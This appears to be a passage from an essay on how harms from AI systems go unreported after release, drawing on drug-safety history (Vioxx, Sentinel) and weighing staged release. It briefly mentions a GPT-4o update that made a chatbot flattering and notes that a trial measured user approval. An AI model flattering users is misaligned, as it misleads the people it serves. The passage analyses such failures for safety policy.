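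If a developer waits for 20 reports before acting and 1% of harms are reported, 2,000 people are harmed first. That total does not depend on how common the fault is or how many people use the system. The fault's frequency affects only how long the total takes to reach, from days for a common fault to years for a rare one. If 10% of harms were reported, the total would fall to 200. A better reporting channel may therefore prevent more harm than a considerable improvement in testing.

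In practice, the share of incidents that get reported may be very low. None of Austin's school bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, although some of them must have seen one pass a stopped bus. They had children to watch, and drivers pass stopped buses all the time. For AI in medicine, nobody knows the share. *From model failure to system harm* points out that reports after release don't give a reliable estimate of how often harm occurs. Of 266 reports it cites on devices with machine learning, only 16% described actual harm. Official recall counts are also incomplete, because a company can fix a fault with a software update without calling it a recall.

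Reporting can also harm the person who does it. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* examined very serious drug reactions and described repercussions for 11 clinicians who had reported them. Articles on the reactions appeared a median of 7.5 years after the FDA approved the drugs.

A better reporting channel doesn't help if the victim doesn't know what caused the harm. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, but it stayed on sale for years before its withdrawal in 2004. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* notes that this happened despite "murmurings of its side effects". Suppose a drug raises the yearly number of heart attacks among 1,000 elderly patients from ten to 12. Doctors can't tell which two of the 12 the drug caused, so they have nothing to report. The excess appears only when somebody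 compares many people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. After Vioxx, Congress required the FDA to build a national system for making such comparisons from health records, and the agency launched it in 2008 as the Sentinel Initiative.

AI could cause plenty of this kind of harm. People became ill from taking the wrong dose, lost money on bad investments and failed to get jobs long before chat assistants existed. If an assistant makes any of these 5% more common, each victim will see an ordinary misfortune. Then s is zero in the formula, so complaints will never trigger an investigation.

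### Staged release

The main response to these risks is to release a system in stages. The developer lets its own staff use it first, then a few customers, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. Hospitals can do the same with silent trials and pilots. A staged release reduces u in the formula while the developer knows least about the system. If the new version gets 1% of use for the first two weeks, a fault that causes harm once in a million uses causes 14 harms in that time instead of 1,400.

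In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused a model during internal deployment, when only people inside the company were using it. Stopping at that stage causes little disruption because no customer depends on the model yet. The pause also counts in favour of staged release, since a stage is useless if the company always moves on to the next one. But the account comes from OpenAI itself, and a company has more reason to publicise a problem it caught than one it let through.

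A small first stage also makes faults harder to see. With 14 harms in two weeks, and 1% of them leading to a report, the developer would have only about a 13% chance of receiving even one complaint. It would then probably release the system to everyone. To gain much from a staged release, the developer has to examine the early conversations far more closely than it could examine all of them later. One per cent of 100 million daily uses is a million, so three days of use would have a 95% chance of including the fault at least once, but a person or software would still have to recognise it.

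The developer must also measure whether the model's answers are good for users. OpenAI first tried the GPT-4o update on a small share of users, but the trial recorded whether they liked the answers instead, which made the release look like a better idea. If the developer chooses the early users at random, it can at least compare them with everyone else, much as Sentinel compares patients, and so detect some harms that no user would report.

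Staff and early customers also aren't typical users. OpenAI's employees know more about AI than most people and are probably less likely to believe a flattering chatbot. People who plan to misuse a model may wait for the general release, when they can hide among millions of other users. Internal use is also not a safe first stage for agents that can act on the internet, as an incident affecting Hugging Face showed in the same month that OpenAI gave its account.

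A limited release would have to last longer than any developer would accept to reveal slow effects. The first safety event for a new drug came after a median of 4.2 years, and no company will keep a model from the public for that long when a better one comes out every few months. For medical devices, Lee and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which clearances expire unless the company supplies evidence from actual use. A company could then sell its product at once but would have to look for slow harms to keep selling it. For AI models, a regulator would have to decide whether evidence about one version counts for the next, because few versions stay in use long enough to produce their own evidence.
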